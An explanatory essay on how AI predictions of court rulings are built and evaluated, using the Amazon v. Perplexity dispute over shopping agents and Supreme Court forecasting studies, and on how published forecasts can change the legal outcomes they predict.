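# How AI Predictions of Court Rulings Could Change the Law They Predict, and the Legal Singularity Hypothesis

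## Predicting what courts will do: the background

Legal prediction is the practice of forecasting how a court will decide a case or a question of law. Lawyers have always done this for their clients, relying mostly on experience. Researchers have tried it with statistical models since the 1970s, and today anyone can ask a chatbot. People use these predictions to decide whether to sue or settle, and sometimes they drop a plan that a judge might have allowed.

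An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, can also act on a forecast. Suppose that in February 2026 a firm's AI purchasing agent is signed in to the firm's account at an online shop and is about to order printer paper. The shop's owner has announced that AI agents may not use the site. US federal law forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and no appeals court has settled whether an agent with the account holder's permission also needs the shop's. The agent has to order or refuse, so it estimates how a court would rule and acts on the estimate.

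A real lawsuit over this question was under way at the time. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can shop for users. The nearest precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. According to the law firm Jones Day's note on the dispute, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that ruling let a platform shut out a third party even where users had willingly shared their passwords, though no court had yet applied it to AI agents. In March 2026 a federal trial judge in California sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) summarises the judge's view that the user's permission did not amount to permission from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the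 order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the customer is the one who "accesses" Amazon and the assistant is only the customer's tool.

A February forecast of "unlawful" would have seemed right in March and wrong in August. It could also have prevented the August ruling. If Perplexity had believed the forecast and withdrawn the assistant, there would have been no appeal, and the 2016 precedent would still be the best guide for anyone else facing the same choice.

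This raises two questions. The first is what happens to law when many people, firms and agents behave this way, so that forecasts help determine which disputes arise, which of them reach a judge, and what material later models learn from. The second is whether the process could end with no uncertainty left in the law, a prospect the tax scholar Benjamin Alarie named the "legal singularity" in *The Path of the Law* (2016).

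### How rules grow, and why most disputes never test them

In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, a higher court's ruling on a point of law, called a precedent, binds the courts below it, and later panels of the same court normally follow it too. Only the court's answer to the question it had to decide, on the facts that mattered, is binding. A later court with different facts may extend the precedent or "distinguish" it, which means explaining why it does not apply to the new case.

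The Perplexity appeal is an example of this method. In the earlier Facebook case, Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court concentrated on authorisation and, as Ropes & Gray note, assumed that the company had "accessed" Facebook's servers. Ten years later, the question in the Perplexity appeal was whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Ninth Circuit thought this was closer to a 2022 dispute in which a trial court had declined to hold the maker of a browser extension liable for collecting data already on the user's machine.

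The ruling therefore added to the law, but only narrowly. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A product whose own servers contact the shop directly might still break the statute, and Amazon is still free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. Courts can settle these open questions only when new disputes raise them.

Courts must wait for one party to bring a dispute and another to contest it. Lawyers call a case a test case when a party brings or defends it at least partly to obtain a ruling on an unsettled or disputed point. Perplexity has talked about its defence against Amazon in those terms. Its spokesman promised to keep fighting for users' right to choose their own AI (*Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, The Indian Express), although a statement to the press is weak evidence of motive. Amazon also continued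 the fight after losing the ban, asking the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026).

Few litigants persist to trial, because a trial usually costs the two sides together more than it is worth to them. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000, both sides put the claimant's chance of winning at 60 per cent, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. The claimant can expect to gain $45,000 from a trial ($60,000 less costs), and the defendant can expect to lose $75,000 ($60,000 plus costs). Any payment between those two amounts leaves both better off than a trial would, so they have good reason to settle. Many other disputes end even earlier, because the injured person never finds a lawyer, the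 lawyer turns the case down, or the defendant just pays.

A settlement ends a dispute and normally leaves no precedent. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying publicly available data from a website was not access "without authorization" under hacking law, and that holding still binds. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in a consent judgment, a court order on terms the parties have agreed, which gave LinkedIn $500,000 and a permanent injunction. No appeals court ruled on the contract question. Judges publicly decide only the disputes that remain after all this filtering, and those decisions are what a model can study.

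### Holmes and the "bad man"

The best-known theory of legal prediction is much older than the software. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts and later a US Supreme Court justice, presented it to law students in an 1897 address, *The Path of the Law*. He said that by "the law" he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He argued that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state and clients want to know when it is likely to be used against them. Lawyers base their predictions on statutes, textbooks and reports of old cases, and much of their skill lies in leaving out facts that won't affect the ruling. A lawyer does not mention that the client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because the court will act the same way regardless.

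To keep law apart from morals, Holmes told his listeners to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. To this man, a legal duty is a forecast of what a court will do to him if he fails to perform it. His duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. A fine and a tax of the same amount are also the same to him, unless the law attaches some further consequence to one of them. Holmes was not recommending this attitude, and he called the law the deposit of a people's moral life.

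The rest of Holmes's argument is quoted less often and is hard to reconcile with any hope of perfect prediction. He thought it a fallacy that anyone could work out a legal system from general axioms, like mathematics. He believed that behind the logic of a judgment lies a choice between competing policies, often an unconscious one, and he warned that "certainty generally is illusion". The Perplexity ruling illustrates his point. The court reasoned from the text that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person. It was also concerned that the opposite reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI-assisted browser.

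Holmes also believed that predicting court decisions was manageable, because the courts in any one jurisdiction restate nearly the whole body of law over a generation. That belief was reasonable in 1897, but it depends on a steady flow of decided cases across all areas of law, and widespread forecasting might change that flow.

How much of a theory Holmes intended is disputed. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, thinks that later generations read their own ideas back into the essay, and that Holmes's taste for radical phrasing led him to overstate his point. The sentence about prophecies has had formidable critics as a definition of law, most notably H. L. A. Hart, who objected that it ignores people who treat a rule as a reason for acting. It is still a good description of what a client wants from a lawyer. Alarie took his title from Holmes's essay, along with the remark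 that the future in law belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

### Who uses legal predictions

Litigants and their lawyers have been forecasting rulings the longest. They do it to decide whether to sue, what to offer, and which arguments to spend money on. A lawyer paid only out of the winnings uses the forecast earlier, to decide whether to take the client. Mackaay and Robillard used machine learning to predict judgments as early as 1974, according to McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, and Lex Machina began selling litigation forecasts to lawyers in 2010. But McBride, writing just after the first products built on GPT-4 appeared, found very few companies selling predictions of judgments. Search and document review had done far better commercially.

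Litigation funders pay the costs of someone else's claim in return for a share of any money recovered. The forecast outcome largely determines what a claim is worth to them. They won't fund a claim with a poor forecast, and if the claimant cannot pay for the case alone, no court will hear it.

Tax advisers usually work before there is any dispute. A client wants to know whether a planned transaction will survive a challenge by the tax authority. In the United States, the adviser's written opinion often states how likely that is, in phrases such as "more likely than not". The client then goes ahead, changes the plan or abandons it. If the plan changes, the forecast does not appear in any court record, which makes this use of prediction very hard to study.

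AI agents are the newest users of court predictions, though so far this use is more often proposed than documented. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People use computers to commit crimes and other legal wrongs, and capable agents could do the same, so the paper calls for agents designed to respect the law. Such agents need a way to tell what is illegal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, observe that an agent would be too slow to be of much use if it sent every doubtful point to a human lawyer. They therefore count "judgment prediction" among the crucial tasks. An agent might treat an action as legal or illegal according to what it expects a court to do. They add that prediction is "not the whole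 picture", because law also depends on explaining conclusions.

Judges also make predictions. To decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, a judge has to estimate who is likely to win in the end. Both 2026 rulings in the Amazon case were on preliminary injunctions, so the Ninth Circuit's holding was formally about Amazon's chances of winning. Software may come to play a part in these estimates. McBride reports that senior judges in England and Wales have endorsed systems for predicting judgments, and that vendors have been pressing public authorities to adopt them.

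### Predicting, interpreting and deciding

Most of these users would ask "is this legal?", which doesn't distinguish between predicting, interpreting and deciding. Predicting means saying how likely a court is to rule a certain way, and a prediction can use any information that improves it, including who the judge is. Interpreting means working out what the legal materials require and defending the answer with reasons. The judge's identity is not one of those reasons, and an interpretation can be sound even if a court has rejected it. Deciding means using a court's authority. A decision takes effect because the right official made it in the right way, and a mistaken decision stands until the same court or a higher one undoes it.

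The Amazon case shows how a prediction, an interpretation and a court order differ. In February 2026, a lawyer could have read *Power Ventures*, noted that Perplexity had ignored Amazon's warnings, and given Amazon a 70 per cent chance of an injunction. Without contradiction, the same lawyer could have read the statute, concluded that the customer is the one accessing the site, and thought Perplexity had done nothing unlawful under it. In March the judge ruled for Amazon, so the prediction came true. The ruling made the lawyer's interpretation no stronger or weaker as an argument, and the order had legal force whether or not that interpretation was right, until a higher court displaced it.

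The difference between predicting and interpreting the law matters in practice to the designer of a law-following agent. In a workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such an agent should be a textualist, who keeps to the words of a statute, or a purposivist, who reads them in light of the statute's aim. Someone has to make that choice if the agent is built to interpret the law, whereas an agent built purely to predict rulings only has to identify which approach the likely judge takes.

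McBride similarly argues that a model's output is neither legal reasoning nor a ruling with legal effect. The claim about reasoning is weaker because it rests on models up to GPT-4, and legal performance has improved since then. O'Keefe and colleagues record that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. McBride would reply that a good answer does not prove that any reasoning produced it, and exam grades cannot settle that. The claim about legal effect does not depend on how good the models get, because even a forecaster that was right every time would have no power to order anyone to do anything.

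A tool can still change what people do, and McBride's larger point is that it can alter legal outcomes by shaping what lawyers and citizens expect. When the purchasing agent refuses to order the paper, it makes no legal decision, but the shop wins anyway and the customer has no ruling to appeal.

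## How accurately AI predicts court decisions

The purchasing agent's refusal is only as sound as the forecast behind it, and for most courts there are few reliable measurements of forecast accuracy. The best evidence comes from the US Supreme Court, which decides around sixty argued cases a year and publishes the briefs, the transcripts and each justice's vote. In April 2026 a researcher reported a model that correctly predicted the result in 82 per cent of one term's cases. Always predicting that the justices would overturn the lower court would have been right in 73 per cent.

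### Building a prediction model

A researcher builds a model from past cases, recording inputs and a target for each. The inputs are facts available before the ruling, such as the area of law, who the parties are, or the text of their written arguments. The target is the outcome the model has to predict, which for an appeal court is usually whether the judges affirm or reverse the decision under appeal. During training, software searches for patterns that connect the inputs to the target.

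In the 1970s, Mackaay and Robillard used nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, to predict the outcomes of Canadian tax disputes about real estate. The program finds the few past disputes most similar to a new one and predicts the outcome that most of them had. If a taxpayer bought land with borrowed money, sold it within a year and had done the same before, the program predicts whatever happened to most sellers like that. Later methods use much more information, but they also predict new cases from past decisions.

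A model can score perfectly on its training cases by memorizing the outcomes, so researchers have to test it on other cases. One common approach is to hold back a random portion of all the cases for testing. Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, objects in *The Predictable Court* (2026) that this overstates the accuracy of a model of the Supreme Court, because cases in the same term share a political climate and the same relations among the justices. A model trained on half of a term's cases has already learned something about the conditions that affect the other half. Litigants have only past cases to learn from, so Stiglitz trains on earlier terms and tests on a later one.

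Accuracy is the share of outcomes a model predicts correctly. Anyone pricing a settlement also needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, both sides put the claimant's chance of winning at 60 per cent and had $30,000 of room to bargain. If the claimant had relied on software that put her chance at 90 per cent, the predicted winner would have been the same, but she would have expected $75,000 from a trial after costs. That is the most the defendant would pay, so there would have been no room to bargain.

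### Supreme Court forecasts before 2026

Computer models beat legal experts in early contests to predict US Supreme Court decisions. Stiglitz recounts that Theodore Ruger and colleagues tested a statistical model against 83 law professors and appellate lawyers on cases from the term that began in October 2002. The experts gave forecasts only in their own fields. The model used six facts about each case, including which court it came from and what kind of party was appealing. It got 75 per cent of the cases right, while the experts' individual forecasts were right 59 per cent of the time. Pooling the experts' forecasts by majority vote raised their accuracy to 66 per cent.

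In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a more general model, which predicted each term from 1816 to 2015 based on the terms before it. It correctly predicted 70 per cent of case outcomes and 72 per cent of individual votes. This was a harder test than predicting a single term, because the court's membership and the kinds of cases it heard changed completely several times over the period.

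Human forecasters then improved, partly because they could listen to the oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question both sides' lawyers. Blackman had started an online prediction league, FantasySCOTUS, in 2009, and its best players have correctly predicted up to 85 per cent of cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). The players' combined forecast has been less consistent. It was right in 81 per cent of cases in October Term 2021, 75 per cent the next year and 83 per cent the year after, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2022*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports 76 per cent of 55 cases for October Term 2024. Because accuracy changed by six to eight points each year, any result from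 a single term calls for caution.

### Stiglitz's test on October Term 2024

Stiglitz collected about 1,000 decisions, with some 9,000 votes, from the term when Justice Kagan joined the court in 2010 up to October Term 2024. For each case he gathered the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. He used large language models to extract the legal stakes from these documents, along with details such as how often each justice questioned each side and how critical the questions were. He left out press commentary. Some earlier models had used the date of the ruling, but he left it out too, because a long wait can be a sign that the justices are divided.

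He then took Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to adapt, and trained it further on data from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The resulting "Experience Model" estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse in each case. To forecast the result, a simulation uses these probabilities to draw nine votes 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counts how often a majority reverses.

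The table compares the model's results for October Term 2024 with those of the crowd, two older methods that Stiglitz re-ran on the same term, and a strategy of always guessing "reverse".

| Forecaster | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' method | 68% | 75% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
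| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68% | 72% |
| Experience Model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |

Always guessing that the justices will reverse works well because they choose their own cases and seldom take one just to affirm the lower court. They reversed in 41 of the 56 cases in the test, or 73 per cent. Older methods look weak against that baseline. When Stiglitz limited the Katz method to information available at the time of argument, it also scored 73 per cent, so in that term it was no more accurate than always guessing reversal.

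The Experience Model got 46 cases right, five more than it would have by always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz's tables imply that it predicted "affirm" only nine times and was right in seven of those cases, which accounts for the whole gain. Tossing a coin for those nine cases would produce seven or more correct answers about one time in eleven. The model may well have skill at predicting outcomes, but one term is too little to establish it. Its lead over the human crowd is equally weak evidence of skill, since the crowd got 42 of its 55 cases right.

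The crowd predicted individual votes clearly better than the model did, but the comparison is uneven. The players could read commentary and revise their forecasts until shortly before the ruling, while the model's forecasts were fixed when the argument ended. The model predicted 74 per cent of about 500 votes correctly, against 65 per cent for the constant guess. Its advantage over that guess is easier to believe for individual votes, although the nine votes in one case are far from independent.

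Knowledge of the rulings may also have leaked into the test. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the term began, so it could not have learned the results. But the models that extracted information from the filings may have been newer, and if so, knowing the rulings could have influenced their summaries. Stiglitz does not discuss this possibility.

Calibration is the more novel part of the work, and it lets Stiglitz use the probabilities to study which disputes reach court. The forecast probability of a vote to reverse differed from the actual frequency by about six percentage points on average. He also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for a reversal, 0 for an affirmance), so lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes, against 0.35 for a forecaster who was certain of reversal every time. That baseline is easy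 to beat because the Brier score penalizes misplaced certainty heavily. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65 per cent chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23. The model's advantage over this kind of constant forecast is smaller for whole cases, where it scored 0.16 against about 0.20 for a forecaster who said 73 per cent each time.

Stiglitz adds that the model was right in every case where it was at least 75 per cent confident. That would be very useful to a litigant if it continued. But a well-calibrated model should have got a few of those cases wrong, so the perfect record is probably due in part to the small number of cases.

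Most of the model's mistakes were predictions of reversal in cases that the Court affirmed. It correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 affirmances, which Stiglitz attributes to the model defaulting to reversal, the usual result, whenever the evidence in a case was weak. It did worst in criminal procedure, with 6 of 10 cases right, and best on the rulings issued in June. It also made mistakes about individual justices. In *Thompson v. United States*, it predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold Thompson's conviction for making false statements to a bank regulator. Both voted to reverse, because the statute punishes "false" statements and does not mention misleading ones. Stiglitz suspects that the model gave too much weight to their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants and too little to their attachment to the words of a statute.

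### Forecasting before the argument

To find out how much oral argument contributes, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without any data from it. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent of votes and 71 per cent of cases. The second version got 40 of the 56 cases right, one fewer than always guessing "reverse" would have. It predicted "affirm" seven times and was right three times.

The briefs and the lower court's opinion gave the model no detectable advantage over guessing in picking winners, though they helped somewhat with individual votes. A difference of one case is too small to show that the model is worse than guessing. Without the transcripts of oral argument, it predicted only about 55 per cent of Justice Gorsuch's votes correctly. With them, its accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points for each of Justices Gorsuch, Sotomayor and Jackson, but barely changed for Justices Alito,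 Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh.

The 82 per cent forecast comes too late to guide the expensive decisions. By the time a case is argued in the Supreme Court, the parties have paid for trial-court proceedings, usually an appeal, and a full set of briefs. The decisions to sue, settle early, fund a claim or drop a product all come before then. Even the weaker version had a lower court's ruling and both sides' finished arguments to work from. Someone deciding whether to sue has neither, and the purchasing agent has even less information because its dispute has not happened yet.

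The weaker model's probabilities might still be useful in bargaining, because a forecast that moves from 73 to 55 per cent changes what the case is worth even though the predicted winner is the same. However, Stiglitz does not report calibration for the version without argument, so we can't tell from his results whether its probabilities are reliable.

### Asking a chatbot

Lawyers are more likely to give the briefs to a general-purpose language model and ask who will win than to train a model of their own. Stiglitz reports that Amit Haim and colleagues found that several general-purpose models correctly predicted between 76 and 82 per cent of cases from October Term 2023, slightly below the human crowd's 83 per cent.

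In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) give reasons to discount scores like these. They tested four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every argued case of October Term 2025. Some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the standard measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success at predicting individual justices' votes came from the court's usual ideological line-up, with little analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

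A model can score well on a case while missing the issue that decides it. Suppose the court reverses 9–0 on a procedural point, and a model has predicted a 6–3 reversal along ideological lines. The model gets the result and two thirds of the votes right, but a lawyer who relied on its prediction would have prepared the wrong argument. Feldman (2026) points out in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that a model can also get most of the votes right and the result wrong. If the court affirms 5–4 and the model is wrong about only one justice in the majority, it gets eight of the nine votes right but predicts the wrong winner.

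Another problem with tests on decided cases is that a language model may have already seen the rulings. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) tried to avoid this by publishing forecasts before the ruling. It gave three commercial legal AI products the main filings and the argument transcript in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case in which police had obtained location data from Google to find out whose phones were near a bank robbery. On the appeals court, 14 of 15 judges had voted to let the prosecution keep the evidence, but all three products predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2.

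Feldman reports that the Supreme Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. After the argument, the Associated Press had thought the justices were inclined to side with the police, so the products predicted the answer to that question better than the reporters did. However, none of the products predicted the actual split, and the constant guess would also have been "reverse." The authors had warned in advance that one case, with one run of each product, could not establish reliability.

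The wording of the question also matters. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a case from other researchers' experiment on professional judges and students. Precedent strongly affected the rulings of both the model and the students, while sympathy for a party did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Changing the instructions did not make the model behave more like a judge. GPT-4o is now an old model, but anyone who asks a chatbot how it would rule can still mistake the answer for a forecast of what a judge will do.

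### Lower courts and scores above 90 per cent

Most disputes that reach a judge end in a trial court or a first appeal, and predictions may be more or less accurate there than at the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court's cases are unusually hard because many involve conflicting precedents, whereas lower courts handle many routine matters under settled rules. Stiglitz regards the federal appeals courts as a promising next step because they decide more cases and precedent constrains them more.

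But much less is usually known about how a particular lower-court judge thinks, according to the National Law Review article. Sometimes the parties don't even know who the judges will be. Stiglitz notes that three federal appeals courts reveal the panel only on the morning of the argument. The records are also patchy. When researchers used several legal research products to count the summary-judgment opinions one Texas federal judge had written in patent cases, the totals ranged from 9 to 32.

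Researchers have nevertheless built models for many other courts, including US trial courts, the European Court of Human Rights, and courts in France, China, Brazil and Turkey. Some of these researchers report scores above 90 per cent. McBride finds that systems with a sound experimental design are typically less accurate, and two flaws explain much of the difference.

One problem is leakage, which means that the inputs contain information about the outcome. Published judgments usually include a summary of the facts, and for many courts that summary is the only description of a case that a researcher can easily get. But a judge or clerk normally writes it knowing who won, and selects facts that support the ruling. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on the fact that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. A summary that emphasizes this fact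 strongly hints at the result. In February 2026, a lawyer would have had two conflicting accounts of the technology and no way to know which detail would matter. A model given the court's own summary and the statutes the court cites is classifying a finished decision, so its score is a poor guide to how well it would predict the outcome of a new dispute.

The other flaw is testing a model in a narrow field and treating the score as a measure of legal prediction in general. Statistical methods work very well when courts have applied the same short list of factors to hundreds of similar disputes, because a model can estimate how much each factor counts. That skill does not transfer to a question like Amazon's, where the courts first had to work out what "access" means for a new kind of product.

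The best-known accuracy claims come from tax. Authors linked to Blue J, a Canadian company that sells tax forecasts and that Benjamin Alarie co-founded, claim accuracy above 90 per cent for one doctrine of US tax law. They have a commercial interest in the figure, and a client would want an independent test on later cases before relying on it. The client should also ask how often the tax authority wins under that doctrine. If it wins 85 per cent of decided cases, always predicting that it will win is 85 per cent accurate, and software that scores 91 per cent improves on that by six percentage points. That improvement could still be worth paying for if the client's transaction resembles those courts have already ruled on. For a new kind of transaction, accuracy on past cases offers little reassurance.

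## How a prediction can change the outcome it predicts

Researchers call a prediction performative when people's responses to it change the outcome it predicts. For example, a lawyer might read before trial that her client has a 20 per cent chance of winning and stop looking for witnesses. The client is then more likely to lose, and if he does, the forecast will look accurate. Stiglitz's forecasts could not affect the results in this way because he tested his model on cases the Supreme Court had already decided.

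A performative prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives an example of each from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps her well. Someone checking the records later would count the first prediction as correct and the second as wrong, even though the second helped the patient.

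### Error, change over time and gaming

A forecast is performative only if a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. Many forecasts fail for reasons unrelated to anyone acting on them. For example, if a lawyer overlooks a precedent, her forecast is just as bad whether or not she shares it.

The law can also change for reasons unrelated to predictions. When the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August 2026, older forecasts about shopping assistants went out of date, whatever they had predicted. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish such external changes from changes that a model causes. For example, a hospital's patients may be older because the population is ageing, or they may arrive in a different pattern because a triage model now directs them. In both cases, the developer sees the model's accuracy fall. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on newer cases,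 which they can do without finding out why the old cases stopped being typical.

Gaming a model means changing its inputs to get a better prediction. If a lawyer learns that a litigation funder's software gives higher scores to claims with many documents, she can pad the file to raise the score without strengthening the claim. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which gave the field its name, treats gaming as a special case of performativity because the model has changed the data. In its simulated credit market, loan applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines, which lowers their predicted risk but not their chance of defaulting. The ordinary definition of performativity is narrower and requires the outcome itself to change. Padding the file would meet that definition if it won funding that paid for a better case.

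### When a public prediction can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that the tools of economics and statistics could not produce valid economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the formal reply to Morgenstern came in the 1950s. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked under what conditions a public prediction will come true even though people have reacted to it. Herbert Simon studied the same problem in election forecasts that year.

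To see how their answer works, suppose a company publishes a forecast for one kind of lawsuit, workers' claims for unpaid overtime. The forecast, p, is the share of these claims that workers will win at trial, from 0 to 1. Lawyers and employers read it and act on it. The share that workers then win, y, depends on the forecast:

y = R(p)

The response function R(p) gives the share of claims that workers win after everyone has seen a forecast of p. A forecast of 0.4 comes true if workers then win 40 per cent of the claims, so a prediction is self-consistent when p = R(p).

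At least one such prediction exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proof uses the gap between outcome and forecast, R(p) − p. The share of claims that workers win is always between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. Because the gap also changes without jumping, it must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast equals the outcome.

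The proof shows that a self-consistent prediction exists, but not how to find it or whether there is only one. Continuity is also a strong assumption in legal practice, where people often use cut-offs. For example, a tax adviser may write "more likely than not" at 51 per cent but not at 49, so a small change in the prediction can abruptly change what a client does. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a market economy, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless it used a very narrow class of data, even if the economy was otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct public prediction exists in principle.

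### Four response functions

The table uses invented numbers to show four ways people might react to the overtime forecast. In each row, the company first publishes a forecast of 0.4. It then measures the share of claims workers win while that forecast is public, publishes that share as its next forecast, and repeats the process. This is a simple form of retraining. To estimate R for a real court, researchers would have to show different forecasts to people with similar claims and compare the results.

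| Who reacts | R(p) | Forecasts, in order | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' lawyers | 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 | 0.6 |
| Litigation funders | 0.2 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Employers' insurers | 0.8 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | none |
| Workers with weak claims | 1.1 − 1.2p | 0.4, 0.62, 0.356, 0.673 | 0.5 |

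In the lawyers' row, lawyers who are paid out of the winnings put more hours into a claim when the forecast is good, so each ten-point rise in the forecast raises the share of wins by five points. Each retraining halves the forecast's remaining distance from 60 per cent, so the company soon has an accurate forecast. But that figure depends partly on the forecast itself. Workers win 60 per cent of claims when their lawyers have read a forecast of 60 per cent, and they might have won 45 per cent if nobody had published one.

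In the funders' row, funders pay for an accountant to reconstruct the worker's hours only if the forecast is at least 0.5. Workers win 80 per cent of claims with the accountant's evidence and 20 per cent without it. If a company's forecast starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.2 and stays there, but if it starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.8 and stays there, even though the workers' claims are the same. Either company could point to years of accurate forecasts, with the same Brier score of 0.16. If the initial 0.4 was a guess from thin data, workers keep losing winnable claims for as long as funders rely on the forecast, and no one could detect the problem from the company's track record.

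R jumps in that example, yet two self-consistent predictions exist, so continuity is sufficient for such a prediction but not necessary. The jump is not the reason there is more than one, because a smooth R can also have several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. With the smooth response function in the paper's example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each equal the resulting probability of a run.

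The insurers' row reverses the funders' numbers. When the forecast is 0.5 or higher, insurers hire specialist lawyers to defend the employers, and workers win only 20 per cent of claims. When it is lower, insurers send a junior lawyer and workers win 80 per cent. Every forecast the company can publish is wrong, because the insurers' response moves the result to the other side of 0.5. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever. More data wouldn't help, because the company already counts the wins accurately each time.

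In the last row, the forecast changes who sues. Only workers with strong evidence sue when the forecast is low, but when it is high, law firms advertise and many people with thin evidence join in. Each ten-point rise in the forecast therefore lowers the share of wins by twelve points. (The share can't go below 0 or above 1, so R stops at those limits.) A forecast of 0.5 would come true, but retraining moves the forecast away from 0.5, and the error grows by a fifth each time. By the ninth retraining, the company forecasts that every worker will win, and from then on its forecast alternates between 1 and 0.

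If the company knew R, it could solve p = 1.1 − 1.2p and publish 0.5 immediately. Without knowing R, it could still approach 0.5 by moving each new forecast only halfway from the old forecast to the latest result. Starting from 0.4, its next two forecasts would be 0.51 and 0.499.

### Models that retrain on their own effects

Real software makes a different forecast for each case, based on its facts. Perdomo and colleagues extended the theory to models of this kind. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people use the model. Machine learning normally treats this distribution as fixed. If it depends on θ, there are two different ways for a model to be the best available:

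- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error after release, with each model judged on the data that its own use would produce.

In the lawyers' row, publishing 0.6 is stable because workers do win 60 per cent of claims, and the average squared error is 0.24. If the company published 1.0 instead, lawyers would work as hard as they could and workers would win 80 per cent. The forecast would be 20 points too high, but the average squared error would fall to 0.20, because an 80–20 split is easier to predict than a 60–40 one. The optimal forecast in this example is therefore the false 1.0 rather than the stable 0.6.

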